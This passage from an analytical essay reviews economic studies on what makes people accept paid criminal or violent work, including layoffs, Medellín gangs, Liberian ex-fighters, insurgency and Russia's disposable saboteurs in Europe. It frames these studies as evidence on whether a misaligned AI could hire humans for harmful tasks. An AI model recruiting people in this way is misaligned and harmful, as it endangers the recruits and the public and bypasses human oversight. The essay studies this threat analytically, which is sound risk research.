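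This calculation leaves out people who were already jobless and found work even harder to get, so the real effect could be larger. Rose suggests that policing, opportunities for crime, the drug trade and social conditions may matter more than the formal job market for the people most likely to commit serious crimes.

Two other explanations are less convincing. Congress extended unemployment benefits during the recession, which may have prevented some crime, but many of the people most likely to offend would not have worked the 680 hours in the previous year that Washington required. Layoffs may also not have led to crime in those years, but Rose found a clear increase when he pooled roughly 450 layoffs from different years, 111 of them from 2008 and 2009.

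A slump can therefore push some people into crime without noticeably raising the national crime rate. The national rate matters little to someone trying to recruit a few people. But people with criminal records are often out of formal work even in good times. On average, fewer than a third of the offenders in Rose's full data had a formal job in any given quarter. A recruiter looking for people with criminal records and no formal job would find many of them without a recession.

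### Working for a gang

Most of the crimes in these studies do not need a recruiter. A laid-off man who robs a shop has usually decided to do it himself, and nobody pays a man to commit domestic violence. Drug trafficking is closer to a job, since it often involves a supplier or a boss. In Britto and colleagues' data, trafficking made up 10.0% of prosecutions, theft 9.4% and robbery 6.5% (*Supplement to "The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil"*, 2022). Trafficking prosecutions rose by more than half after layoffs. Some of this increase may come from people who accepted work from a criminal organization, but the court data do not show who approached whom.

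In Medellín, gangs recruit young men without good jobs. Khanna and colleagues cite interviews describing how gang members befriend young men who hang around the neighborhood and offer them money. Yet the gangs' foot soldiers earn well above the national minimum wage. The large supply of idle young men has not pushed foot soldiers' pay down to that level, perhaps because recruits want compensation for the danger or because gangs pay for loyalty.

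The study closest to the recruitment claim, *Formal Employment and Organized Crime* (Khanna, Medina and colleagues, 2022), used a rule in Colombia's health insurance system rather than layoffs. Households with a poverty score below a cutoff could get free insurance, but anyone who took a formal job lost it for themselves and their dependents. Formal workers had to pay 4% of their wages for insurance, and their employers paid another 8.5%. The rule therefore made a formal job worth less to people just below the cutoff than to almost identical people just above it. In terms of the reservation price, it lowered w for the people below the cutoff.

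The researchers followed young men in Medellín who were 13 to 18 years old in 2005 and counted their arrests up to 2013. They treated a type of offense as gang-linked if police had connected more than 30% of arrests for it to a criminal organization, where such records existed. These offenses included homicide, extortion and car theft. Among men just below the cutoff, arrests for violent gang-linked crimes were 0.46 to 0.72 percentage points higher, depending on how wide a range of scores the researchers compared. The average rate over the whole period was 1.4%, so the increase was a third to a half. Arrests for gang-linked property crimes were also higher, by about 0.66 points.

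Crimes that police rarely linked to gangs, such as rape and marijuana use, did not rise significantly. Gang-linked crime rose most in neighborhoods where gangs were already most active. Reported household income did not fall, although people may have hidden some of their earnings. The researchers conclude that the men were choosing an occupation and were probably not acting out of desperation. Brazil's laid-off workers seem to have committed crimes because they needed cash, whereas in Medellín it was apparently enough that lawful work became less attractive for more young men to join organized crime.

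The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The share of men in formal jobs was about 1.1 points lower just below the cutoff in 2009, which is less than the combined rise in violent and property arrests linked to gangs. The two figures cover different age groups, and the arrests built up over several years, but the effect on crime still looks surprisingly large for a small change in employment. The classification of arrests as gang-linked is also imperfect, since a man arrested for stealing a car may have been working alone.

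The concentration in gang neighborhoods suggests that worse legal job prospects matter more when a recruiter is nearby. A misaligned AI could contact people online in places where no gang operates. But Medellín's gangs can meet recruits in person and win their trust over time, which would be much harder for an unknown client on the internet.

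## Former fighters in Liberia: what a small rise in income did to recruitment

The layoff studies count arrests and prosecutions, which rarely show whether anyone tried to recruit the offender. A field experiment in Liberia gives more direct evidence about recruitment, because recruiters for a war in a neighboring country appeared during the experiment. Blattman and Annan (2016), in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion*, tested whether farm training, supplies and counseling would draw former fighters away from illegal work. Men who joined the program did less illegal work and became less interested in fighting abroad as mercenaries.

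### The program and the men

Liberia's two civil wars, from 1989 to 1996 and from 1999 to 2003, killed nearly a tenth of its 3.5 million people. By 2008 about 9,000 former fighters in remote areas were living off illegal mining, logging and rubber tapping, according to government and UN estimates cited in Blattman and Annan's 2014 draft, *Can employment reduce lawlessness and rebellion*. Armed groups in the region had recruited men like these across borders for decades.

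The nonprofit Action on Armed Violence ran the program. For three or four months, men lived at a training center, where they learned to grow crops and raise animals, took literacy lessons and attended "life skills" classes on anger, trauma and settling disputes. Staff then took them to a community of their choice, helped them get access to land and gave each man about $125 worth of tools and supplies in two installments. The program cost about $1,275 per person.

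More men wanted to join than the centers could hold, so the researchers chose at random whom to invite. The study covered 1,123 men in 138 communities, and 640 of the men received an offer. On average, they were 30 years old, had about six years of schooling and had earned about $47 in cash in the previous month. Roughly three quarters had belonged to an armed faction, though only 17% reported fighting on the front lines. The study left out 27 former generals because the UN thought it too risky to refuse them a place.

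Surveyors interviewed 1,025 of the men about 14 months after the training. Only about three quarters of those invited had attended, so the researchers calculated two effects:

effect on participants = average effect of the offer ÷ share of invited men who attended

The effect on participants is about 30% larger than the effect of the offer, assuming the offer made no difference to men who turned it down.

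### More farming, but some illegal work continued

Men in the comparison group worked about 49 hours a week, nearly 16 of them in illegal mining, logging or rubber tapping. Participants spent 3.7 fewer hours a week on illegal work and 4.1 more on farming, while their total hours barely changed. They earned about $12 a month more than the comparison group's $94. That difference could be due to chance, but participants also had more land, better housing and more household goods, which suggests their incomes had risen.

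However, hardly any of them gave up illegal work altogether. Innovations for Poverty Action, the research nonprofit that carried out the fieldwork, reported that the share of men doing some illegal work fell from 44% before the program to 42% two years later, and that it fell by the same amount in both groups.

Blattman and Annan's *Appendix for online publication* (2016) explains this with a model of how a man divides his time. He does some illegal work if

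illegal wage − expected punishment ≥ value of his time + distaste for the work

This is the reservation-price formula applied to a single hour of work. Each extra hour of farming brings in less than the last, so a man may farm until illegal work pays better and then switch. Combining several kinds of work also protects him if a harvest fails, since these men had almost no access to insurance or credit. Someone with a lawful job may therefore still be available to a recruiter, especially one who wants only a few hours of work.

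### Recruiters for the war in Côte d'Ivoire

President Laurent Gbagbo of neighboring Côte d'Ivoire lost an election in November 2010 and refused to accept the result. Both sides gathered forces, and by March 2011 the country was at war. Former commanders in Liberia called secret meetings of ex-fighters, and men who went to fight were offered $500 to $1,500. "Some of us are not working," one recruit told Reuters.

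The follow-up survey took place from February to June 2011, so Blattman and Annan could ask about recruitment as it happened. They counted 12 signs of involvement, and the average man in the comparison group reported 0.94 of them. The count was about 25% lower among participants. The published *Appendix for online publication* gives the effect of the offer on each answer, including these:

| Answer | Men not offered the program | Effect of the offer, in percentage points |
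|---|---|---|
| Talked to a commander in the last three months | 45% | −8.3 |
| Someone had approached him about going | 7% | +0.1 |
| Someone had promised him money to go | 3% | +0.1 |
| Received an invitation to a secret meeting | 4% | +0.3 |
| Attended a secret meeting | 3% | −1.0 |
| Planned to move toward the border | 10% | −1.7 |
| Would go for $250 | 1% | −0.5 |
| Would go for $500 | 3% | −0.7 |
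| Would go for $1,000 | 8% | −3.2 |

Only the changes in talking to a commander and, just barely, in willingness to go for $1,000 are large enough to distinguish from chance. Recruiters approached, invited and promised money to men in both groups about equally often, but men who had been offered the program were less willing to go. This suggests that the program changed how men responded to recruiters more than how often recruiters contacted them.

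The answers about pay give three points on F(b), the share of people willing to accept an offer b. Raising the offer from $250 to $1,000 increased the willing share from 1% to 8%, which implies an elasticity of about 1.5. This estimate is rough because the 1% is rounded and the question was hypothetical. An offer of $1,000 was more than ten months' cash earnings, yet 92% of the comparison group did not say they would go for it. Most of the price of recruiting these men must therefore have been compensation for danger and reluctance, even though most had belonged to an armed group before.

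Being offered the program cut the share of men willing to go for $1,000 from 8% to about 5%. Judging by the comparison group's answers, lowering the recruiter's offer by $300, to about $700, would have had the same effect. The extra income seems too small to explain this, because a participant who left for six months would give up only about $72 in extra earnings. The estimate may be too high, since the true fall in willingness could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 6 percentage points. Or a slightly better life may have made men less willing to risk it, which would raise the payment they required by more than the wages they would lose.

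### Men who were waiting for money

Nearly 30% of graduates chose supplies for raising pigs or poultry. They received materials to build pens, but the animals never arrived because of supply problems. Some months before the follow-up survey, Action on Armed Violence told these men they would get about $100 in cash instead, but didn't give a date. They were still waiting when the surveyors came.

The men awaiting cash cut back on illegal work the most. *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, reports that they spent 32% fewer hours on it than the comparison group, while the other men offered the program spent 15% fewer. An index of all the recruitment questions fell about two and a half times as much for the men awaiting cash as for the other men offered the program.

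Better farm work can't explain the difference, because the men awaiting cash farmed no more than the comparison group. Blattman and Annan think they were afraid of missing the payment. Mining and fighting would have taken them away from their villages, and travel was slow and expensive. If R is the promised payment and s the chance of losing it by leaving, the reservation price becomes

p = w·t + q·C + m + s·R

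Blattman and Annan conclude that expected future payments may deter people more than help they have already received. In Brazil, unemployment benefits seemed to prevent crime by giving laid-off workers cash when they needed it. The Liberian men had not yet received the money, so it could only have influenced them because they risked losing it.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. The men chose their own supplies, so those who wanted animals may have differed from the rest. Blattman and Annan checked 19 characteristics and found that only farming experience clearly predicted the choice, but the groups may have differed in ways they did not check. The gap between the two groups in hours spent on illegal activities could also be due to chance, and the gap in the recruitment index is only marginally statistically significant.

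### Better prospects or changed attitudes?

Blattman and Annan doubt that the life skills classes and counseling reduced recruitment by changing the men's attitudes, because the program had little effect on the things the classes were meant to change. Participants were about as aggressive as other men, approved of violence about as much, were just as likely to use a wartime nickname and had as many friends who were former fighters. Since the men's work and income had changed but their attitudes apparently had not, Blattman and Annan favor the opportunity-cost explanation. They add that grievance and ideology played little part in the illegal work and mercenary jobs open to these men. A small rise in income might matter less in a conflict where people fight for a cause.

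A later re-analysis makes this explanation somewhat less certain. De Chaisemartin and Behaghel (2015), in *Estimating the effect of treatments allocated by randomized waiting lists*, found a flaw in the usual analysis of programs that fill their places from a randomly ordered list. Organizers go down the list until every place is full, so the last person to get an offer always accepts it, which leaves slightly too many willing people in the group with offers. If five people apply for three places and one of them would refuse, willing people will make up, on average, 85% of those who get an offer and 80% of those who do not.

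Correcting for this made the fall in recruitment activity among participants 51% larger, bringing it to about 38% of the comparison group's average. The fall in illegal work shrank from 3.7 hours a week to 3.2, which is still a reduction of about a fifth. The correction also made the decline in participants' ties to former commanders larger and statistically significant. Former commanders did much of the recruiting, so weaker ties to them could partly explain the fall in recruitment. However, men who had been offered the program reported about as many approaches and invitations as men who had not.

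### Self-reported answers and a short war

All of these results depend on what the men told surveyors, and participants may have wanted to seem law-abiding. Blattman and Annan reply that participants who wanted this would also have claimed to be less aggressive, since the classes had stressed it, but participants did not report less aggression. In a related study in Monrovia, the capital, researchers spent three days with each of 240 men and compared what they learned with the men's survey answers about theft, drug use and gambling. The two generally agreed 70 to 85% of the time, and taking part in a program did not make the answers less accurate. But that study did not cover mercenary work. The men awaiting cash also had another reason to seem law-abiding if they thought their payment depended on their answers.

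As far as the researchers know, nobody in the sample went to fight. The war ended abruptly in April 2011, when French and UN forces helped capture Gbagbo. The survey therefore measured interest in fighting and early contact with recruiters. Some of the men who said they would go might have changed their minds.

De Chaisemartin and Behaghel used data on the same men, so their work is not an independent replication, which would need another group of men and another wave of recruiters. Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2017) later ran an experiment on cash transfers and job training in Afghanistan, but its title refers to support for insurgents, not willingness to join them. According to Blattman and Annan, an earlier trial of cash grants in postwar Uganda raised incomes a good deal but changed social and political behavior little. This fits their view that the Liberian program worked through money.

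### From former fighters to ordinary workers

The experiment is the most direct evidence so far that better lawful prospects can make people less willing to accept a recruiter's offer. Applying it to unemployment requires assuming that worse prospects make people more willing. That is plausible, but losing a job may not simply have the opposite effect of gaining a small farm income.

The program also left the wider labor market almost unchanged. The *Appendix for online publication* estimates that the men offered places typically made up only 1 to 5% of the adult workforce in their villages. Recruiters therefore had no reason to change what they offered, though they might in a slump.

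The levels of willingness among these men probably do not apply to people in general. Most of the men had belonged to armed groups, and some still knew the commanders who were recruiting. An office worker who has never committed a crime would presumably be much less willing to fight for $1,000, although a misaligned AI could ask for something far less extreme than fighting.

The finding about promised payments applies best to tasks that put the payment at risk. A Liberian miner who left his village to fight might miss the money. A laid-off worker waiting for severance pay can photograph a building in an afternoon and still collect the severance. An expected payment would deter someone from knowingly committing arson only if getting caught meant losing the money.

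Improving people's prospects is also an expensive way to keep them from being recruited. The program cost $1,275 per participant and reduced the share of participants willing to fight for $1,000 by about 4 percentage points, which works out to roughly $31,000 for each man who was no longer willing. It also raised incomes and reduced illegal mining, so this figure doesn't fairly measure its overall value. But a government protecting a large population this way would have to pay for everyone at risk, while a recruiter pays only those who accept.

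## Unemployment and insurgency in Colombia, Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines

A slump makes a whole area poorer at once, whereas the Liberian program reached only a few men in each village. A slump can also change how much there is to steal, how many soldiers patrol the roads and what local people will tell them. Two well-known studies compared whole districts over time and got opposite results. One found that violence in Colombia rose where farm wages fell. The other found that insurgents in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines attacked less when unemployment was higher.

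### Coffee and oil in Colombia

*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2008) studies the war between Colombia's government, left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries. It uses a record of more than 21,000 war-related events from 1988 to 2005, which a Colombian research center compiled from newspapers and from reports by Catholic priests. The final version, published in 2013, compares 978 municipalities.

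Colombian coffee grows on steep slopes where machines can't easily harvest it, so farmers hire pickers for up to five months a year. In 1997 coffee provided 30% of rural jobs. Then Vietnam and Brazil expanded their exports, and by 2003 the price paid to Colombian growers had fallen by about half. (The study reports this as a 68% fall because it measures changes in logarithms.) Fighting in Colombia might also affect the coffee price, so Dube and Vargas used only the price movements they could predict from the exports of Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. They then tested whether violence rose more in municipalities that grew more coffee.

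The fall in coffee prices led to an estimated 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more war deaths each year in Colombia's average coffee municipality than in places without coffee. The extra deaths total about 1,000 over seven years.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The 2008 draft, which used a simpler method, put the increases at only 4 to 8%. But the published percentages could be too low, because Dube and Vargas divided the total change by the seven years of the slump, although their regression already counts attacks per year. Taken literally, the regression implies that the average coffee municipality had 0.63 more guerrilla attacks a year at 2003 prices than at 1997 prices. The average across all municipalities was 0.49 attacks a year.

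Violence may have risen because rural workers were earning less. Estimates from household surveys imply that the fall in coffee prices cut their hourly pay by about a third and their hours by about a quarter, relative to areas without coffee, so their earnings roughly halved. The estimate for hourly pay is only marginally significant. Armed groups were recruiting from the same rural workforce. The paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the minimum wage, and the FARC, the largest guerrilla army, gave its members food, clothing and occasional payments. Nobody counted how many people joined, so the link between lower wages and recruitment is an inference.

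Dube and Vargas also tested other explanations. Farmers might have drawn in armed groups by replacing coffee with coca, the raw material for cocaine, but coca growing did not increase significantly more in coffee areas. The result also held when they excluded municipalities with any recorded coca. The army had not withdrawn either, since government attacks in coffee areas increased as the coffee price fell.

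Oil had the opposite effect. Its price nearly quadrupled between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by 14% more in the average oil-producing municipality than in places without oil. Wages there did not change detectably, because oil employs few people. But local governments received more royalties, and paramilitaries stole from those governments and from the pipelines. They also kidnapped more politicians and community leaders. Guerrilla attacks, clashes and deaths did not rise significantly.

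### Wages and the size of the prize

Dube and Vargas explain both results with a model by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, in which people can either work or join an armed group that steals from the rest of the economy. Let L be the total number of people, w the wage, K the amount of capital (such as oil wells and machinery) and r the return on each unit of capital. If G people join armed groups, they take a share S of everyone else's income and divide it equally. People keep joining until a member's takings equal what a worker has left after the theft:

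(S ÷ G) × [w × (L − G) + r × K] = (1 − S) × w

Dividing by w and rearranging gives

G ÷ S = L + (r ÷ w) × K

Each new member adds less to the total stolen than the one before, so G ÷ S rises as the groups grow. The size of the groups therefore depends on r ÷ w, the return on capital relative to wages. A higher coffee price raises wages relative to the return on capital, so fewer people join. A higher oil price has the opposite effect.

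The model also implies that a slump that cuts wages and returns on capital by the same proportion would not drive anyone into an armed group, because there would be less to steal and less to earn. But if AI lowered wages while making the owners of machines richer, it would combine the effects of Colombia's coffee slump and its oil boom. The extra wealth to steal would matter mainly to gangs and others who live by theft. A misaligned AI that paid its recruits a fee would benefit only from the lower wages.

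### Fewer attacks when unemployment was higher

Berman, Callen and colleagues (2009), in *Do Working Men Rebel?*, tested the idea behind many aid programs in war zones, that men with jobs are less likely to fight. The final version appeared in 2011. In their version of the opportunity-cost theory, each potential insurgent has a threshold wage above which he prefers lawful work. If there are N such people and F(w) is the share whose threshold is at or below the going wage w, then

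number of insurgents = N × (1 − F(w))

Here F counts the people who stay at work, whereas the F(b) used earlier for job offers counted those who would accept. Suppose there are 10,000 potential insurgents and wages are high enough to keep 95% of them at work, so 500 fight. If wages fall and that share drops to 94%, 600 fight. When few people fight, a small change in the share who prefer to work can greatly change the number of fighters.

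Wages usually fall as unemployment rises, so the theory predicts more insurgents and, in most circumstances, more attacks. Berman and colleagues tested this by estimating

attacks per 1,000 people = district effect + β × unemployment rate + period effect + error

As in the layoff studies, the district effects remove lasting differences between places, and the period effects remove national trends. The theory predicts that β is positive. The data on attacks, which include 148,546 incidents in Iraq, came from military reports, and the unemployment rates came from household surveys.

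| Country and period | Areas compared | Average unemployment | Attacks per 1,000 people when unemployment rises one point | Chance of a link this negative if the true link were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2004–2007 | 104 districts | 11.7% | 0.0071 fewer per quarter | About 10% |
| Philippines, 1997–2006 | 78 provinces | 10.5% | 0.0015 fewer per year | Under 1% |
| Afghanistan, 2008–2009 | 363 districts | 24.1% | 0.0005 fewer per month | About 8% |

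The estimated link between unemployment and insurgency is negative in all three countries, though only the Philippine estimate is convincing on its own. If the three wars are independent tests, the combined data reject a positive link with more than 99.9% confidence. Under the least favorable assumption about how the errors are related, the confidence is still about 98%. Attacks that killed civilians had no significant link to unemployment.

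In Berman and colleagues' regression for Iraq, a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment went with about 3% fewer attacks. The paper's text gives a figure roughly a hundred times larger, which does not match the regression. The paper also cites a study by Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2010), which found fewer Palestinian suicide attacks when unemployment was higher.

The negative link between unemployment and attacks is surprising because violence destroys jobs by closing shops and frightening off investors. That should make the two rise together even if unemployment never led anyone to fight.

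### Security measures, spoils and tips

One possible explanation is that the measures that stop attacks also hurt the economy. Checkpoints, curfews and concrete walls keep insurgents from moving around, but they also keep traders from reaching markets. Berman and colleagues point to the West Bank and Gaza in the 1990s, where Israeli restrictions on movement caused very high unemployment. On this explanation, unemployment has no effect on violence, and the army's measures both raise unemployment and reduce violence. The walls built in Baghdad during the 2007 "surge" of US troops cannot fully explain the negative link there, since it was already strong in 2004 and 2005.

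Another possibility is predation, as in Colombia's oil areas. A prosperous district has more worth fighting over, so violence may be higher where more people have jobs. People may also find it easier to fight for a cause once their families have enough to eat.

The remaining explanation is that information becomes cheaper. Armies routinely pay for tips about insurgents, and people with less income will accept smaller payments for tips. The same budget then buys more tips, which help soldiers find insurgents before they attack.

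To narrow these down, Berman and colleagues calculated "insurgent precision", the share of attacks on government and allied forces in which no civilians died. It averaged 92% in Iraq. Many insurgent groups there wanted to avoid killing bystanders, because angry residents might inform on them. A fall in precision therefore suggests that insurgents were under pressure and had switched to less accurate methods that exposed them less. If tips or security measures caused the fall in attacks, precision should drop as unemployment rises, especially in crowded districts.

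The data fit this. In an Iraqi district with 5,000 people per square kilometer, a one-point rise in unemployment was associated with a fall of about three percentage points in precision. The Philippines showed a similar pattern in 2001–2003 and 2006 but not in 1997–2000. This test cannot separate the effect of tips from that of checkpoints, and it neither supports nor rules out predation. It is evidence against the idea that unemployment made people too resentful to help the government, because that would have made it easier for insurgents to operate.

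### Slack lowers prices for the defender too

The argument about tips applies the reservation price to informers as well as recruits. Like a recruit, an informer gives up some time, takes a risk and may have to overcome loyalty or dislike of the authorities. If a slack labour market makes people readier to take money from a recruiter, it should also make them readier to take money for reporting one. The British paid for information on this basis during the insurgency in Malaya. They offered insurgents set sums to surrender, with more for higher ranks, and paid anyone whose tip led to an insurgent's capture or death 75% of that insurgent's surrender payment.

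If the price of a tip falls by 10%, the same budget buys about 11% more tips. More tips mean a higher chance of being caught, q, which raises the price of recruits. In the formula used earlier,

p = w·(t + q·T) + q·A + m

slack lowers w, but cheaper tips raise q, so p could move either way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a job takes 10 hours, the wage is $20 an hour, and the recruit thinks he has a 5% chance of being caught. A conviction would cost him 2,000 hours of work and another $40,000 in fines and other losses. Leaving out moral reluctance, he would need $200 for his time and $4,000 for the risk. A 10% fall in wages lowers the total by $220. But if lower wages also make tips cheaper to buy, and this raises the chance of being caught from 5% to 5.3%, the recruiter saves nothing. When fear of punishment makes up most of the price, a small change in the risk can outweigh a substantial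 fall in wages.

Berman and colleagues had no data on what anyone paid for tips or how many tips they received, so their proposed mechanism, that unemployment makes tips cheaper to buy, remains a plausible conjecture. It also depends on the defender still having money for rewards during the slump. Foreign armies in Iraq and Afghanistan did not rely on local taxes, but a police force that does might have to cut its rewards just as informers become cheaper. Informers also need information to sell, and they may have none if the principal has kept its identity hidden.

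### Three doubtful assumptions about recruits

Berman and colleagues list three assumptions that people often make, without stating them, when they argue that jobs reduce insurgency.

One assumption is that insurgency is a full-time occupation, so a man with a job cannot also be an active insurgent. But he may be able to work by day and fight occasionally, just as the former fighters in Liberia combined farming with illegal work. A job can still deter people from part-time crime, because they might lose the job if caught.

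If an insurgent group depends on a few people who can plan operations or build equipment, a jobs program for laborers will not affect those people. They probably have better ways to earn a living than most, and a slump may have to be severe before they need the money. People who expect jobs for the least employable men to shrink the pool of recruits also tend to assume that insurgency needs little skill.

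The most important assumption is that insurgents are short of recruits. A group that already has more volunteers than it can arm or hide doesn't benefit from having more. Many writers on guerrilla war, from Mao onward, have thought that insurgents depend mainly on the population keeping quiet about them. Orders captured from al-Qaeda in Iraq fit this view. One told fighters to stop killing people other than spies, soldiers and police, because otherwise "people will start fighting us in the streets".

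### Why districts and individuals can give different answers

Studies of individuals compare people who face much the same police, recruiters and opportunities for theft. The men who joined the Liberian program lived near men who did not, and both groups heard about the same war. Any difference in their behavior therefore comes from their own circumstances. When a whole district becomes poorer, everything else can change as well:

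change in attacks = effect of more willing recruits + effect of a smaller prize + effect of cheaper tips + effect of any change in security

The last three terms may all be negative. For example, if extra recruits would raise attacks by 5% and extra tips would cut them by 8%, attacks would fall by about 3%, even though each person who lost a job became more willing to fight. Berman and colleagues accept this possibility, writing that unemployment may still add to violence at the margin but that other forces outweigh the effect.

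The two district studies also differ in why people lost income. The coffee price fell because of decisions in Vietnam and Brazil, so the Colombian results are good evidence that falling farm income causes violence. Unemployment in Iraq had many causes, including the army's own checkpoints, and Berman and colleagues say their results do not show that creating jobs would increase violence. Both studies can therefore be right. The Colombian study is better evidence of the effect of losing income, while the other shows that unemployment and attacks do not always rise together.

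The number of attacks is also an imperfect measure of the number of insurgents. Attackers may live in another district, and if insurgents drive the government out of an area, there may be little fighting left to record. The second problem could have distorted the Afghan results, because the government had given up parts of the mainly Pashtun regions. But weak government control would only be expected to push the link between unemployment and attacks toward zero, and Berman and colleagues found a more strongly negative link in those regions than in the country as a whole.

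The studies of individuals are more informative about whether a jobless person is more likely to accept an offer. The district studies matter more for whether cheap recruits would lead to more successful attacks, since the other side can respond.

### What later studies found

More than 350 quantitative studies have tested whether dependence on commodities leads to conflict. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) combined the results of 46 natural experiments and found that, on average, price changes did not affect the likelihood of conflict. However, according to *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025), the 46 studies together indicate that higher farm prices reduce conflict in the regions that produce the crops, while higher prices for oil, gas and hand-mined minerals increase it. Prices for commercially mined minerals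 make no difference. Colombia's experience with coffee and oil therefore seems fairly typical.

Full-scale civil wars had looked like an exception, because the one study in the meta-analysis that tested whether farm prices affect their outbreak found little effect. Ciccone attributes this to how the study measured prices. Researchers usually give each country a price index, which weights the world price of each commodity by its share of the country's exports. If the weights change over time, the index can move even when world prices have not. For example, a country sliding toward war may export less coffee, which lowers the weight on coffee in its index. The index then partly reflects the approach of the war that researchers are using it to explain.

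Ciccone used the same data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 and kept the weights fixed. With fixed weights, a rise in farm prices of one standard deviation, a typical year-to-year movement, lowered the chance of a civil war breaking out by about 30%. The effect was larger in sub-Saharan Africa after 1980. With changing weights, the effect was generally less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. There is a good reason to prefer fixed weights, but the result is less secure because it depends on that choice.

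These price studies support the opportunity-cost theory for farm workers in poor countries, where a fall in crop prices can take away much of people's income and armed groups may already be nearby. They are weaker evidence about unemployment in rich countries, where benefits and savings make up for some of the lost income and few people live near an armed group that is recruiting.

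## Russia's paid saboteurs in Europe

Russia's intelligence services can recruit in European countries where no armed group operates, because they reach people by phone. Since 2022, recruiters working for Russia have messaged strangers and offered them small sums to photograph a railway, deface a monument or burn a warehouse. Those who accept are often called disposable agents. They are the closest human parallel to people hired by an AI agent for harmful work, because in both cases whoever is hiring is far away, hides their identity and relies on messages and money.

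In March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine, and filmed the blaze. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old in contact with the Russian mercenary group Wagner, organized the attack. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that British investigators found the three did not know they were working for Russia. But they knew they were committing arson, so their pay still had to compensate them for the risk of prison, which it would not have if they had thought the job was harmless.

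### Why Russia began hiring strangers

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) cites figures from the risk firm Dragonfly showing that Russian officers carried out 64% of the incidents it recorded before 2022, but fewer than one in ten since 2024.

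Western officials say that Russia's intelligence services replaced officers with criminals, migrants and the unemployed, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe*. Former Wagner members, who had recruited soldiers in poor Russian regions, then looked for people in Europe who were short of money.

Russia made this change because it had lost its own staff. Europeans had not become noticeably cheaper to hire, since the EU's unemployment rate stayed close to 6% from 2022 to 2024, near its lowest on record. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted two cases of arson or serious sabotage in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Russia found people without a slump, though a slump might have led to even more cases.

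The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, found that sabotage linked to Russia rose 16% in the year to September 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson attacks rose from seven to 14, and incidents with explosives from four to 11. IISS classes most of the people involved as unskilled and mass-recruited. A smaller group of semi-skilled proxies increasingly uses explosives, while Russian officers handle the most important targets themselves.

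### Who accepts the work

The most detailed public data on the recruits come from two think tanks, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC in Bratislava. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) covers 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people who took part. About 95% of these people had no formal ties to Russian intelligence. The report sorts the recruits into five overlapping types. For example, someone with a criminal record may also travel abroad for a job.

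| Type | How many of the 172 | What ICCT reports about their money or work |
|---|---|---|
| Young people | 25 aged 21 or under, including 11 under 18 | Many were in vulnerable situations, such as refugees without a stable income |
| Settled migrants from former Soviet states | The largest group, but no count given | Often unemployed, in debt or in blue-collar jobs |
| Criminals, hooligans and extremists | 44 with a criminal record, 12 hooligans, 10 with far-right links | Recruiters often used the hooligans for assaults or beatings; nothing on lawful jobs or debts |
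| Supporters of the Kremlin | 26 | Often paid several thousand euros |
| Travelers | About half | Most received a few hundred euros |

The settled migrants best support the idea that labor market slack helps recruiters. Most were in their thirties to fifties, many were refugees from Ukraine or Belarus, and ICCT describes them as living in precarious conditions. A spokeswoman for Estonia's security service similarly said in OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) that most of the people it catches had criminal backgrounds or lived "in deprived circumstances".

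However, ICCT does not say what share of the recruits were unemployed, or how that compares with similar people who never took a job from Russia. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of the recruits were out of work but only 10% of comparable migrants were. An unemployed migrant would then be six times as likely to become a recruit as one with a job:

(0.40 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (0.60 ÷ 0.90) = 6

If about 40% of the recruits were unemployed, a rise in unemployment among these migrants from 10% to 15% would increase the number of recruits by about a sixth, assuming the newly jobless were recruited at the same rate as those already out of work. If only 10% of the recruits were unemployed, the same rise would add nobody. "Often unemployed" doesn't give the actual share, so it could fit either a large effect or none.

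Money is the main motive in ICCT's data. A former Polish intelligence officer similarly estimated that money is the main driver in about 95% of recruitment cases in Poland. But people with jobs also want money. Journalists working with OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters, posed as an Estonian with a part-time job who wanted to earn extra. The recruiter asked whether he had served in the army, whether he had committed crimes and whether he was working alone, and replied "Too bad you're just one" to the last answer.

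ICCT found that roughly 90% of perpetrators acted with at least one other person, and friends often brought each other in. One person who agrees can therefore bring in several more, so the recruiter has to persuade fewer people than the number of perpetrators suggests.

ICCT also found that recruits often started with simple jobs for very small sums and moved on to arson or explosives for more money. A recruiter loses little if someone takes a trivial job and disappears, and a recruit who has been paid once has more reason to expect to be paid again.

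The word "disposable" is somewhat misleading for these recruits. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied 145 of them and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations and over a quarter had worked in more than one country, although Euronews reported that recruiters rarely use such agents again. *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), a commentary in The Moscow Times, warns that the term draws attention away from undiscovered recruits who are moving on to harder tasks. If Russia reuses recruits, it must value reliability, and unemployment does not make people more reliable.

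### What recruiters promise and what they pay

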